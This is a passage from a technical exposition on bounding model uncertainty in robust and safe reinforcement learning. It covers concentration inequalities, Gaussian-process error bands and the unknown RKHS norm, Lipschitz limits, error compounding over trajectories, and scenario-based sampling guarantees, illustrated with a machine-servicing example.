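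Finally, the environment has to stay the same while the data accumulate. If a change of crew halfway through the logbook raises the probability of a break from 0.1 to 0.3, the overall frequency settles near 0.2, which is wrong for both crews. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) bounds regret, the reward that a learner loses compared with the best policy. In an unchanging environment, the bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps T. If the environment may change a fixed number of times, a modified algorithm has a bound that grows with T^(2/3).

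### When the learner gathers its own data

The derivation treats n as a number fixed in advance. In practice n often depends on the results. An operator who sees three breaks in the first four services will probably stop servicing, and the logbook will then contain few services with a bad record. UCRL2, the algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues, chooses all its own data. It follows one plan until the number of visits to some pair has doubled, then makes a new plan from the updated counts. With ten states and four actions, that means at most about 700 plans in a million steps. (UCRL2 uses its uncertainty set in the opposite way to a robust planner. It acts on the *best* model in the set, which leads it to try actions it knows little about.)

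A bound for fixed n can fail badly if an operator recomputes the Hoeffding margin after every record and stops whenever they like. Each margin has a 5% chance of being wrong, but the operator computes a new one after every record. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that if the operator keeps going, the true probability is certain to fall outside the margin eventually.

The fix relies on the Markov assumption, which lets us treat the outcomes for each state and action as if they were written in advance on a pile of slips, one per visit. The learner's choices determine how many slips it turns over but not what is written on them. If the bound holds simultaneously for the first n slips for every n, it holds for whatever number the learner ends up turning over.

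The union bound can also cover every possible value of n. If the whole experiment lasts 40,000 steps, n can take at most 40,000 values for any pair (a pair with no visits gets no bound), so multiplying the quantity inside the logarithm by 40,000 covers them all. In the ten-state problem, this raises the radius at n = 1,000 from 0.165 to 0.22. If the experiment has no end date, the operator can instead give each n a share δ/(n(n+1)) of the failure probability. These shares add up to δ over all n, and the radius becomes 0.234. That is about 40% wider than 0.165, but it lets the operator collect data in any order and stop at any time.

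*Planning in Markov Decision Processes with Gap-Dependent Sample Complexity* (2020) contains a bound of this kind for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every n at once:

n · KL(p̂, p) ≤ ln(1/δ) + (S − 1) ln( e(1 + n/(S − 1)) )

Pinsker's inequality turns this into an L1 radius, because the L1 distance is at most √(2·KL). In the same problem at n = 1,000, the radius is 0.34, wider than those from the two simple repairs. The conversion also loses what is useful about relative entropy, which a planner can keep by using the relative-entropy ball directly.

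### Other distances and intervals

The worst model in the L1 ball for servicing gives "good" a probability of zero, although five of the ten services left the machine good. A relative-entropy ball excludes every model that gives zero probability to something that has happened, because the relative entropy is then infinite. Like the L1 ball, the relative-entropy ball needs a finite list of possible next states. With the inequality that Mardia and colleagues prove for fixed n, its radii are 0.67 for servicing and 0.0088 for running on, again at 95% confidence for both together.

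The operator can also bound single probabilities with the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution. For running on, its upper limit is 0.120, the break probability at which 100 or fewer breaks in 1,000 days would have a 2.5% chance. The interval covers one yes-or-no event at a time, so the planner has to decide which events matter before seeing the data and split δ among them. That choice is easy in the machine example because good is always better than worn, and worn is always better than broken. It is enough to bound the probabilities of a break while running on, a break during service and a good result from service.

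| Method, at 95% overall confidence | Guaranteed return from servicing | Guaranteed return from running on |
|---|---|---|
| L1 ball | 2.3 | 42.0 |
| Relative-entropy ball | 9.0 | 43.5 |
| Clopper–Pearson limits | 15.8 | 48.0 |

All three methods, applied to the same logbook, lead to the recommendation to keep running. The exact limits do best here because they allocate none of δ to events that can't hurt the operator. If there were hundreds of next states with no known order, the planner would need many more intervals, each with a smaller share of δ.

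Bernstein's inequality gives simpler formulas that also produce narrower margins for rare events. Hoeffding's margin assumes the largest variance a yes-or-no result can have, 0.25. An event with probability 0.1 has a variance of 0.09, so the main term of Bernstein's margin is 0.6 times Hoeffding's. For an event with probability 0.01, it is a fifth of Hoeffding's. Bernstein's margin requires the variance, or an estimate of it from the same data, and includes an extra term that shrinks with 1/n and can cancel the gain when there are few records. The benefit is clear in exploration, where data eventually become plentiful. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis, 2019) uses variance-based intervals to achieve regret that grows with √S, instead of with S as in the bound of Jaksch and colleagues.

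The error can also be measured by the L∞ distance, which is the largest error in any single probability. Its bound needs a union over 2S events instead of 2^S, and in the ten-state problem with 1,000 records the radius is 0.07. *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel, Behzadian and Petrik, 2019) shows that whether this helps depends on the values of the next states. The amount by which an L1 ball lowers the expected value depends only on the gap between the best and worst states. An L∞ ball lowers it by at most the ball's radius times the sum of the values' distances from their median. If nine states are worth 0 and one is worth −5, the L∞ ball lowers the expected value by 0.35 and the L1 ball by 0.41. If the values run evenly from 1 to 10, the L∞ ball lowers it by 1.74 and the L1 ball by 0.74.

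Russel and colleagues compared these sets on RiverSwim, a standard test problem in which a swimmer can take a small reward downstream or swim against the current towards a large one. With 100 records per pair and 95% confidence, the L1 balls from Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities and the L∞ ball all guaranteed the same return, 490, presumably because each was too wide to guarantee more than the small reward. Weighting the errors according to the states' values raised the L∞ guarantee to 7,156. But the inequality used for that figure assumes fixed weights, so the stated confidence doesn't strictly follow if the weights come from values learned on the same data.

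Unlike these distances, the *Wasserstein distance* takes account of how similar two states are. It multiplies each bit of misplaced probability by how far it has to move. If the learned model puts a probability of 0.2 on 3.0 mm of wear that belongs on 3.1 mm, the Wasserstein error is only 0.02. The L1 error is 0.4, the same as if the model had confused a new machine with a ruined one. To use a Wasserstein ball, the planner needs a meaningful distance between states and a limit on how fast the value changes with it. If a millimetre of wear changes the value by at most 30, a ball of radius 0.02 lowers the expected value by at most 0.6.

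An error bound for the Wasserstein distance also requires some control over extreme outcomes. *Simple bounds for the convergence of empirical and occupation measures* (Boissard, 2011) assumes a transport-entropy inequality, which in effect limits how heavy the distribution's tails can be and always holds when the range of states is bounded. *On the Rate of Convergence in Wasserstein Distance of the Empirical Measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2013) gives bounds for finite samples in any number of dimensions and extends some of them to Markov chains, where successive observations are not independent.

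These requirements are worth meeting when the states are continuous. If wear can take any value, no two measurements agree exactly, and every count is 0 or 1. The L1 distance between the observed frequencies and a smooth true distribution is then always 2, its maximum, no matter how many records the operator collects.

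## How is the error bounded when states are continuous?

With no repeated states to count, a planner has to predict what a machine does at 2.37 mm of wear from records taken at 2.31 mm and 2.52 mm. Models of continuous systems usually take the form

next state = f(state, action) + noise

where f is an unknown function and the noise averages zero. The planner fits an estimate of f, and an error bound limits how far that estimate can be from f at every input the policy might reach.

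Data alone can't bound the error at inputs that weren't recorded, because any finite set of records, even noiseless ones, is consistent with a function that jumps to an arbitrary value between two of them. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) calls safe exploration almost impossible when the model is completely unknown. The planner therefore has to assume some relation between the function's values at different inputs. It might assume that the function f is linear, belongs to a particular family of smooth functions, or just has a limited slope.

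### Linear systems

Suppose the next value y is a weighted sum of d known quantities x, such as today's wear and the speed setting, with unknown weights θ:

y = θᵀx + noise

Under this strong assumption, every record is informative about the same d weights, wherever the operator took it. Least squares chooses the weights with the smallest total squared prediction error. A small penalty, λ‖θ‖², keeps the answer unique when there are few records. Deriving the error bound then takes three steps.

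1. Let V = λI + Σ xxᵀ, a matrix that grows with every record. The least-squares estimate is θ̂ = V⁻¹ Σ xy.

2. Substituting θᵀx + noise for y gives θ̂ − θ = V⁻¹(Σ x·noise − λθ). One part of the error comes from the noise and the other from the penalty.

3. Measure the error by √((θ̂ − θ)ᵀV(θ̂ − θ)), which gives more weight to directions with more data. If ‖θ‖ is at most B, the penalty contributes at most √λ·B. The noise terms partly cancel, and with probability at least 1 − δ they contribute at most R√(ln det(V/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)), where R is the scale of the noise (its standard deviation, if it is Gaussian).

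The true weights therefore satisfy

(θ̂ − θ)ᵀV(θ̂ − θ) ≤ r², with r = √λ·B + R√(ln det(V/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ))

The weights that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid around the estimate, which a robust planner can use as its uncertainty set. The bound holds simultaneously after every record, even if the learner chooses its own inputs, so the operator can stop collecting records at any time.

In an example with a single weight, tomorrow's wear is θ times today's, with R = 0.1 mm, B = 1.5, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. After 100 records at about 1 mm of wear, θ̂ is within 0.054 of the true value, and after 400 it is within 0.028. After 100 records at about 0.1 mm of wear, the error can be as large as 0.47, because the same noise is much larger relative to the input. The bound depends more on the sum of the squared inputs than on the number of records.

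With two or more weights, the inputs also have to vary independently. If the operator always sets the speed in proportion to the wear, the two inputs rise and fall together, and no quantity of such data can separate their effects. The ellipsoid becomes thin in one direction and stays long in the other, where only the assumed limit B restrains it. Engineers often add deliberate variation to the inputs for this reason. (How much return a linear controller gives up by planning for the whole ellipsoid is a separate question.)

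At a new input x, the prediction error is at most r√(xᵀV⁻¹x). This bound does not cover error that arises when the true relationship is not linear. The straight line fitted to the dose curve earlier had no sampling error, but it still led to the worst dose.

### Gaussian processes

A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions, and it can represent curves whose shape the planner doesn't know in advance. The planner chooses a *kernel* k(x, x′), which states how closely the function's values at two inputs should be related. A common choice is exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²), the squared-exponential kernel, in which the *length-scale* ℓ sets how quickly the relation fades with distance. Combining this prior with the records gives a posterior mean μ, which serves as the learned model, and a posterior standard deviation σ:

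μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(x)

Here y lists the recorded outcomes, K holds the kernel's value for every pair of recorded inputs, k(x) holds its value for x paired with each recorded input, and λ is the noise variance the planner assumes.

Suppose there is one record, with an outcome of 2, and λ = 0.01. At the recorded input, the mean is 1.98 and the standard deviation is 0.10. One length-scale away, they are 1.20 and 0.80. Three length-scales away, they are 0.02 and 1.00, almost exactly what the planner assumed before seeing any data. A thousand more records at the original input would lower the standard deviation one length-scale away only from 0.797 to 0.795. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2021) shows that the standard deviation at a point falls to zero if records keep accumulating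 ever closer to it, even if they all lie on one line through it.

With a fixed kernel, σ depends only on where the records are, not on their outcomes y, so a surprising outcome moves the mean but does not widen the band around it.

If f really were a random draw from the Gaussian process, μ ± 2σ would contain its value at any one input about 95% of the time. A robust planner needs more than that. The real system is one fixed function, and the band has to contain it at every input simultaneously. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, therefore look for a bound of the form

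|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β·σ(x) for every x, with probability at least 1 − δ

and a valid choice of β is

β = B + (R/√λ) √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) derives this version from results in Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis. With the kernel k(x, x′) = xᵀx′, it reduces to the bound for linear systems above. The determinant measures how much separate information the inputs carry. With R = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the second term of β is 3.9 for 100 records at a single input and about 21.6 for 100 records far apart, but in the second case σ is small in many more places.

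The formula can give usable numbers. In the 2021 tests, with 50 records per dataset and a squared-exponential kernel, β averaged 4.2 at δ = 0.1 and 4.9 at δ = 0.0001. The band contained the true function in all 10,000 datasets for each of the 50 functions tested. Fiedler and colleagues also used such a band to control a simulated mass on a spring with unknown friction. The band restricted the controller much less than the crude initial limits on friction did, and the controller's proven guarantees still held with probability at least 0.999.

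### The norm inside β

The remaining term, B, is an upper limit on the *norm* of f. This norm is defined on the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a space of functions built from weighted sums of copies of the kernel centred at different inputs. For a function f(x) = Σ αᵢk(x, xᵢ), the squared norm is Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ). With a squared-exponential kernel, large and rapid variation in f makes the norm large.

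For instance, if a function equals +1 at one input and −1 at another, its smallest possible norm is 1.4 when the inputs are three length-scales apart, 2.3 when they are one length-scale apart, and 20 when they are a tenth of a length-scale apart. When k(x, x) = 1, |f(x)| also can't exceed the norm at any input.

B enters β directly, so a function with a norm of 10 requires a β above 10. Most users have instead set β to a small constant. Fiedler and colleagues found values of 2, 3 and 4 in published work. They knew of no implementation of the algorithm they studied that used a proven bound. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, also note that users typically choose β heuristically, but they consider the resulting bands very useful in practice.

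### What happened when β was 2

Fiedler and colleagues tested the rule of thumb on 100 random functions on the interval from −2 to 2, each with a norm of exactly 10. For each function they drew 10,000 datasets of 100 noisy records, fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel, and checked on a fine grid whether μ ± 2σ contained the whole function. On average, it failed to contain the whole function in 2,727 of the 10,000 datasets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, which is close to the largest possible for that average, so the rule must have failed almost always for some functions and almost never for others. A user has no way of knowing which kind they have.

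The paper describes drawing inputs only from 0 to 1, which left three quarters of the interval without data and made the rule more likely to fail. Far from the data, the band is roughly ±2, but a function with a norm of 10 may go well beyond that. A planner that stays close to its recorded data would have fewer of these failures.

The second experiment tested how the failures affect SafeOpt, an algorithm that explores to find the input with the highest value, such as the best setting for a controller, while trying never to use an input whose value is below a safety limit. SafeOpt starts from inputs known to be safe. In each round it uses the lower edge of the band and a limit on the function's slope to decide which further inputs are safe, then tries one. Fiedler and colleagues ran several versions on 100 functions, 10,000 times each, with 20 rounds per run. "Performance" in the table is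 the value of the input the algorithm judged best, on a scale where the safety limit is 0 and the true maximum is 100.

| How the algorithm decides what is safe | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8 |
| Formula for β, norm set to 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8 |
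| Formula for β, norm set to 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5 |
| Formula for β, norm set to 20 | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7 |
| Slope limit and noise limit only | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9 |

On the worst function, 2,862 of 10,000 runs (28.6%) were unsafe, compared with an average of 3.95% across functions. The worst case is the relevant one because the guarantee is supposed to hold for whichever function the user has. The formula with the norm set too low was supposed to limit violations to 1% of runs. Its average rate of 0.86% was within that limit, but its rate on one function was 13.4%.

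Setting the norm high enough removed the violations, but even with the exactly correct norm, nearly a third of the runs never started. Doubling the norm raised this share to two thirds.

### Can anyone know the norm?

In these experiments the researchers knew the norm because they had built the functions. A user doesn't know it and can't get an upper limit on it from the data. We can compute the norm of the smoothest function that passes through noiseless records, but this is only a lower limit. The true function passes through the same points and may have a spike between them. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the mathematical descriptions of the norm, including one in which it is a kind of energy in the function's high frequencies. Except in trivial cases, they found none that engineers could use to get a number for the norm from what they realistically know.

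Two recent methods estimate the norm anyway. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) generate a thousand random functions that fit the records and choose a value near the top of their norms as the estimate. In a test on 200 functions, the estimate was too low for two. The proof assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the random functions' norms. They acknowledge that this assumption amounts to a Bayesian prior. The method therefore requires a guess about the norm's distribution instead of its value.

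Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, estimate the true norm by extrapolation. The computed norm rises towards the true one as the records become denser. For functions somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, theory gives the form of this rise, so they fit a curve to it and extrapolate. The method requires noiseless records from anywhere in the domain and does not cover the squared-exponential kernel. It suits a function that engineers can query freely, such as a slow controller they want to replace with a fast approximation, but not a machine that might break while an operator collects the records.

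The kernel can also be wrong. In the 2021 tests, Fiedler and colleagues generated functions with a length-scale of 0.2 and fitted them with a length-scale of 0.5. At δ = 0.01, six of the 50 functions left the band more than 1% of the time. When they instead fitted with too short a length-scale, the band held every time. A shorter length-scale is generally safer because its function space also contains all the smoother functions, although a function's norm can be larger in that space. For functions of one input, the norm can grow by up to the square root of the ratio between the two length-scales.

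Users often choose the length-scale that makes the records most probable. With few records, long and short length-scales may fit almost equally well, and choosing a long one makes the band too narrow between data points. Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, instead find a range of plausible length-scales and build a band wide enough for all of them. Their method also requires a prior, in this case over the length-scales.

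### A limit on the slope instead

The last row of the table dispenses with the norm. It uses *Lipschitz continuity*, which means that the function can't change by more than L times the distance between two inputs:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·|x − x′|

If the noise never exceeds E, then f(x) ≥ y − E − L·|x − x′| for any record y taken at x′. Suppose a setting gives a measured performance of 5, the safety limit is 4, E is 0.2 and L is 3. Every setting within (5 − 0.2 − 4)/3, or about 0.27, of it is safe. Fiedler and colleagues let their algorithm explore only inputs that this inequality proves safe. The algorithm still uses the Gaussian process to choose among those inputs, but an error in β can no longer cause a violation. If L and E are correct, the guarantee holds with certainty.

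A slope limit is easier to discuss than a norm because it has units. An engineer may be able to say, for example, that another millimetre of wear can't raise the temperature by more than five degrees. In a later summary, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest deriving the limit, L, from physics or a detailed simulation.

However, the researchers calculated L from the true function on a fine grid and added 10%. No user would have that information, so the experiments don't show that users can find L in practice. They show that a nearly exact slope limit reduces performance less than an exact norm. Tokmak and colleagues consider L about as hard to estimate as the norm. The steepest slope between two records is again only a lower limit on L, and as Fiedler and colleagues themselves point out, the records needed to estimate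 L would already have to be safe.

The slope can also be steepest where safety is at stake. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system that multiplies its state by a constant a at each step. If the state starts at 1, then after 100,000 steps it has decayed to about 0.00005 with a = 0.9999 but grown to about 22,000 with a = 1.0001. A limit on how fast performance can change with a would have to allow for that jump, and it would then permit only tiny changes to a everywhere else.

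Error bounds based on slope limits also require a lot of data when there are many inputs. If L = 1 and the records are noiseless, an error bound of 0.1 everywhere requires a record within 0.1 of every point. If each input runs from 0 to 1 and distance is the largest difference in any one input, five records are enough for one input, but five inputs need 3,125 records and ten need almost 10 million.

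Lederer and colleagues combine the two approaches. They assume that f is a random draw from the Gaussian process, bound the error on a fine grid with a union bound, and use a Lipschitz constant to cover the gaps between grid points. This bound doesn't require a norm, but its probability covers the random choice of function as well as the noise, so it isn't guaranteed to hold with that probability for every fixed function.

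### From one step to a whole trajectory

The bounds so far limit the error of a single prediction. To estimate a policy's return, the planner feeds each prediction back into the model to get the next one, and the errors build up.

Suppose the real and predicted trajectories start from the same state and follow the same policy, and the model's one-step error is at most ε. Let L now be the most by which one real step can multiply the distance between two states under that policy. If the trajectories are a distance e apart, one step of the real system can stretch this to L·e, and the model adds at most ε of new error. (Additive noise affects both trajectories equally and cancels.) After T steps the gap is therefore at most

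ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹)

The last column of the table below gives a bound on the error in the return, for γ = 0.9 and a reward that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. The bound is the sum of the discounted gaps, εγ/((1 − γ)(1 − γL)).

| L, with ε = 0.01 | Gap after 10 steps | Gap after 50 steps | Error in the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
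| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 9.0 |

When L is below 1, old errors shrink with each step and the gap levels off at ε/(1 − L). When L is above 1, the gap grows exponentially, and once γL reaches 1 there is no finite bound on the return unless the states or rewards are bounded.

L depends on the policy as well as the machine. A system that multiplies its state by 1.1 at each step has L = 1.1 if left alone, but a controller that subtracts 0.3 times the state reduces L to 0.8, so the gap never exceeds 0.05. A policy that reacts sharply to small differences can raise L instead. A one-step error bound that is adequate for one policy may therefore be useless for another.

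Published bounds can grow even faster. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) bounds regret by an expression that contains βᴴCᴴ, where H is the episode length and C is at least 1 plus the system's Lipschitz constant L. When L = 0.9 and H = 50, Cᴴ is at least about 10¹⁴, whereas the gap in the table for L = 0.9 levels off at 0.10. The theorem shows that, for fixed H, average regret shrinks as the number of episodes grows, but it gives no useful figure for any realistic number of episodes.

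### Assuming that the model is calibrated

Many papers assume that the model is *calibrated* instead of deriving β. This means that for some known β, |f − μ| ≤ β·σ holds at every input and after every episode, with probability at least 1 − δ. Ganguly and colleagues describe the assumption as very common. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) proves that its algorithm respects a safety constraint throughout learning if the model is well calibrated. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) assumes calibration, Lipschitz continuity, and a nearly Gaussian distribution of future states.

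A theorem can reasonably assume that the model is calibrated, and one proof then covers many kinds of model. But this assumes coverage rather than proving it. For a Gaussian process, whether the band contains the true system depends on the norm, the kernel and the noise, and a reader who sees only the word "calibrated" may not realise that someone has to supply a value for B.

The gap is wider when the model is a neural network. Ganguly and colleagues cite the norm condition as one way to satisfy their assumption, but their experiments use an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained on the same task. The disagreement between the networks replaces σ. No norm bound applies to such a model, so the good results show that the algorithm performed well on two test problems, balancing a pole and swinging up a pendulum, but do not confirm the guarantee.

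Ganguly and colleagues note that one-step predictions from neural networks can be recalibrated. Recalibration usually means adjusting the predicted ranges until, for example, 90% of them contain the outcome on held-out data. This coverage is an average over inputs like those already recorded, but the theorems require a band that holds at every input simultaneously, including those that only the new policy will reach.

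## Can a finite number of sampled models stand in for the whole uncertainty set?

A planner that can run individual models but can't search the whole uncertainty set can instead plan for the worst of a list of sampled models. The samples may be draws from a posterior, as described earlier. In robotics they more often come from *domain randomisation*, in which engineers vary a simulator's masses, frictions and motor delays within chosen ranges. If the simulator is itself learned, the samples are usually the members of an ensemble of neural networks.

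### What sampling misses

The lowest return over a sample of models from the set can't be below the lowest return over the whole set. The sampled worst case therefore either matches the worst case over the whole set or understates how bad it is.

The gap between the worst sampled model and the true worst case grows with the number of independent errors. Suppose a factory has ten machines, and the true return of each may be up to 1 above or below its estimate. The worst case for the factory is 10 below the estimated total. If the errors are independent and every value in that range is equally likely, the worst of 100 sampled models is about 4.5 below the estimate on average, and the worst of a million is about 7.8 below. With a single machine, 100 samples would come within about 0.02 of the true worst case on average. With ten machines, a sample comes that close only if all ten returns are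 near their lowest values at once, which almost never happens in random draws.

The worst model can also lie between the samples. A robot arm may shake violently with a load of 2.5 kg but behave well with 2 kg and 3 kg, so a planner that samples only those two loads will see no problem. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, call such gaps blind spots. For some sets a planner can avoid them without sampling any models. If V is the value of the next state and the set is a relative-entropy ball of radius ψ around the learned model p̂, the minimum over all the infinitely many models in the ball reduces to a search over one number η:

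min E_p[V] = max { −(1/η) ln E_p̂[e^(−ηV)] − ψ/η : η > 0 }

For servicing a worn machine, where the next states are worth 100, 50 and 0, a radius of 0.1 lowers the expected value from 60 to 40.2. (This ball limits KL(p, p̂), the reverse of the divergence in the counting bounds, so those bounds don't supply its radius.)

In domain randomisation, engineers usually train the policy for its average return over the sampled models, which is less conservative than planning for the worst one. Kim and Sreenath give more weight to the simulated environments where the policy does badly, and limit the relative entropy between the new weights and the old. With ten equally weighted environments, the limit must be at least ln 10, or about 2.3, for all the weight to move to the worst one. A smaller limit keeps the weight spread over more than one environment.

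The planner also has to keep each sampled model fixed for a whole run. Suppose half the draws give a worn machine a 0.85 chance of still being worn the next morning and half give it 0.95. If the planner keeps one draw for the machine's whole life, it finds returns of 42.6 and 69.0 for continuing to run it. If it makes a new draw every morning, the chance averages 0.9, the return is 52.6, and the results no longer show the bad case of 42.6. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) warns that the two procedures are not generally interchangeable.

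### Counting the models that would fail

Missing the worst model matters less if the true model is unlikely to be near it. *The scenario approach to robust control design* (Calafiore and Campi, 2006) therefore replaces the worst case with a limit on the share of models in which a policy fails.

The calculation is simplest for a policy fixed before the models are sampled. Suppose the policy would fail on more than 5% of models, weighted by the sampling distribution. It then has less than a 95% chance of passing on each draw, so the chance that it passes on all N independent draws is below 0.95ᴺ, which is just under 1% at N = 90. If the planner tests the policy on 90 sampled models and sees no failure, it can conclude with 99% confidence that the policy would fail on at most 5% of models. The same 90 draws are enough for one machine or ten, however many states or uncertain parameters there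 are, because the planner is no longer looking for the worst case.

A policy that the planner optimised on the samples needs more of them, because the optimisation may have found a policy that suits those particular models. The scenario theorem accounts for this through the number of decision variables, n. In the form that *Reduced Sample Complexity in Scenario-Based Control System Design via Constraint Scaling* (2024) gives, it requires

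N ≥ (2/α)( ln(1/δ) + n )

independent samples. With probability at least 1 − δ, a policy that succeeds in all of them then fails in at most a share α of models. The theorem assumes a *convex* problem, in which any blend of two settings that work for a given model also works for it.

Suppose a planner tunes a controller's ten gains to get the highest level of performance that it can achieve in every sampled model. The problem has eleven variables, the ten gains and the performance level. For α = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 40 × (4.6 + 11), or 625 samples. Lowering δ to one in a million raises this only to 993, while halving α instead doubles the original number.

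*Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013) uses the binomial distribution to give a sharper version of the guarantee, which needs only 398 samples. The probability of fewer than n failures in N draws, each with a failure probability of α, must be at most δ. If the policy is fixed, only the performance level remains to be chosen, so n is 1 and the condition becomes 0.95ᴺ ≤ 0.01, which again gives 90 samples.

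*Stable and Robust LQR Design via Scenario Approach* (2020) notes that in a convex problem, the number of samples whose removal would improve the solution never exceeds the number of variables, which is why the variables are counted. At most 11 of the 625 sampled models determine the controller above, and the remaining 614 or more test it much as new samples would.

This theorem doesn't apply to most policies, because the return is rarely a convex function of a policy's parameters. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) don't assume convexity. They solve the problem first, then find a subset of the samples that would have led to the same solution. A smaller subset gives a stronger guarantee. However, the guarantee is weaker than the convex one for the same data, and the planner can't know it before solving the problem. If 11 of 625 samples are enough to reproduce the solution, and the planner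 divides δ = 0.01 equally among the possible subset sizes, the limit on the share of failures is 9.9% instead of 5%.

Testing a finished policy on fresh samples is often easier. A neural-network policy with a million parameters would need 40 million samples under the convex formula, even if the formula applied. But once training ends the policy is fixed, so 90 new draws from the simulator are enough to test it, however the engineers trained it. In Calafiore (2017), *Repetitive Scenario Design*, the planner alternates between designing on one sample and testing on another until a design passes. Repeated tests need a union bound, but allowing for ten attempts only raises the number of draws in each test from 90 to 135. These tests are simulated, so a failure can't hurt anyone, as it could in the real trials discussed earlier.

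### Is the true model a draw from the same distribution?

These counts limit the share of failures under the distribution that the planner sampled, not directly in the real environment. If the true model is also a draw from that distribution, the policy's chance of failing in reality is at most α + δ, or 6% in the examples above. *Scenario optimization with certificates and applications to anti-windup design* (2014) notes that the distribution may describe real likelihoods or be only a weighting that the user chose. In domain randomisation it is usually a weighting. An engineer who draws friction uniformly between 0.5 and 1.0 can show that a policy works for at least 95% of that range, but this is little evidence of how it will perform on a floor whose friction is 0.4.

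A posterior is a more defensible estimate of real likelihoods, but it depends on the prior. In the earlier example, service breaks the machine with a true probability of 0.6, although it broke only three machines in the ten recorded services. With a uniform prior, about 1.5% of posterior draws put the break probability at 0.6 or higher, so 90 draws have a 75% chance of including at least one such model. If the operator's prior instead has the weight of 40 services on a newer type of machine, of which four caused a break, the share of such draws falls to about five in a trillion. The scenario theorem still holds for this posterior, but the planner will almost certainly not sample a model as bad as the true one.

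### Drawing functions until one is close to the truth

In *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) treat the true model as a fixed function instead of a random draw. They assume that its norm is at most a known number B, the same assumption that supports the error bounds for Gaussian processes. They then ask how many functions a planner must draw from the Gaussian process posterior for at least one to lie within ε of the true function at every input.

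1. A function drawn from the prior stays within ε of zero everywhere with some small probability, written e^(−φ). The exponent φ measures how hard it is to hit a target of width ε, and it depends on ε and the kernel. Data concentrate the draws, so a function from the posterior stays within ε of the posterior mean at least as often.

2. The true function is generally not at the posterior mean. Moving the target away from the mean lowers the chance of a hit, by a factor of at most e^(−C). Here C is an upper limit on half the squared norm of the difference between the true function and the mean, in the norm that belongs to the posterior's kernel. The planner computes C from B and the data, and the limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ/2.

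3. Each draw therefore hits with probability at least e^(−(C+φ)), and N independent draws all miss with probability at most (1 − e^(−(C+φ)))ᴺ. Setting this to δ/2 and solving for N gives

   N ≥ ln(δ/2) / ln(1 − e^(−(C+φ)))

At δ = 0.01, C + φ = 5 requires 784 samples and C + φ = 15 requires about 17 million. Each additional unit of C + φ multiplies the number of samples, N, by about 2.7. Tightening δ has a smaller effect, since N grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

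C depends on the square of the norm. Before any data arrive, C is B²/2, so a norm limit of B = 10 gives C = 50 and requires about 3 × 10²² samples even if φ is negligible. Data can lower C as the learned function accounts for more of the norm, but noise counteracts this because it leaves the true values uncertain even at the recorded inputs. The method still requires a value for B, which engineers rarely know. It replaces an assumption about where the true model came from with one about how smooth that model is.

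The other exponent, φ, rises as ε shrinks. For the squared-exponential kernel, it grows no faster than ln(1/ε) raised to one more than the number of inputs. For a Matérn kernel, whose functions are rougher, it grows no faster than a power of 1/ε. If halving ε doubles φ from 5 to 10, and C is negligible, the number of samples rises from 784 to about 117,000. The exponents for separate outputs add, so a system with three unknown outputs, each with C + φ = 5, has a total of 15 and needs the 17 million samples.

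With enough samples, at least one is probably close to the truth, but which one is unknown, so the policy must be safe in all of them. It also needs a margin around each sample's trajectory, since a plan that takes the closest sample to the edge of the road could take the real car over it. The margin starts at ε plus the largest possible noise (scaled by the unknown part's effect on the state) and grows along the trajectory with the Lipschitz constant, like the one-step errors in the previous section. The samples alone give an inner approximation of the reachable states, and adding the margins gives a region that contains the true trajectory with probability at least 1 − δ.

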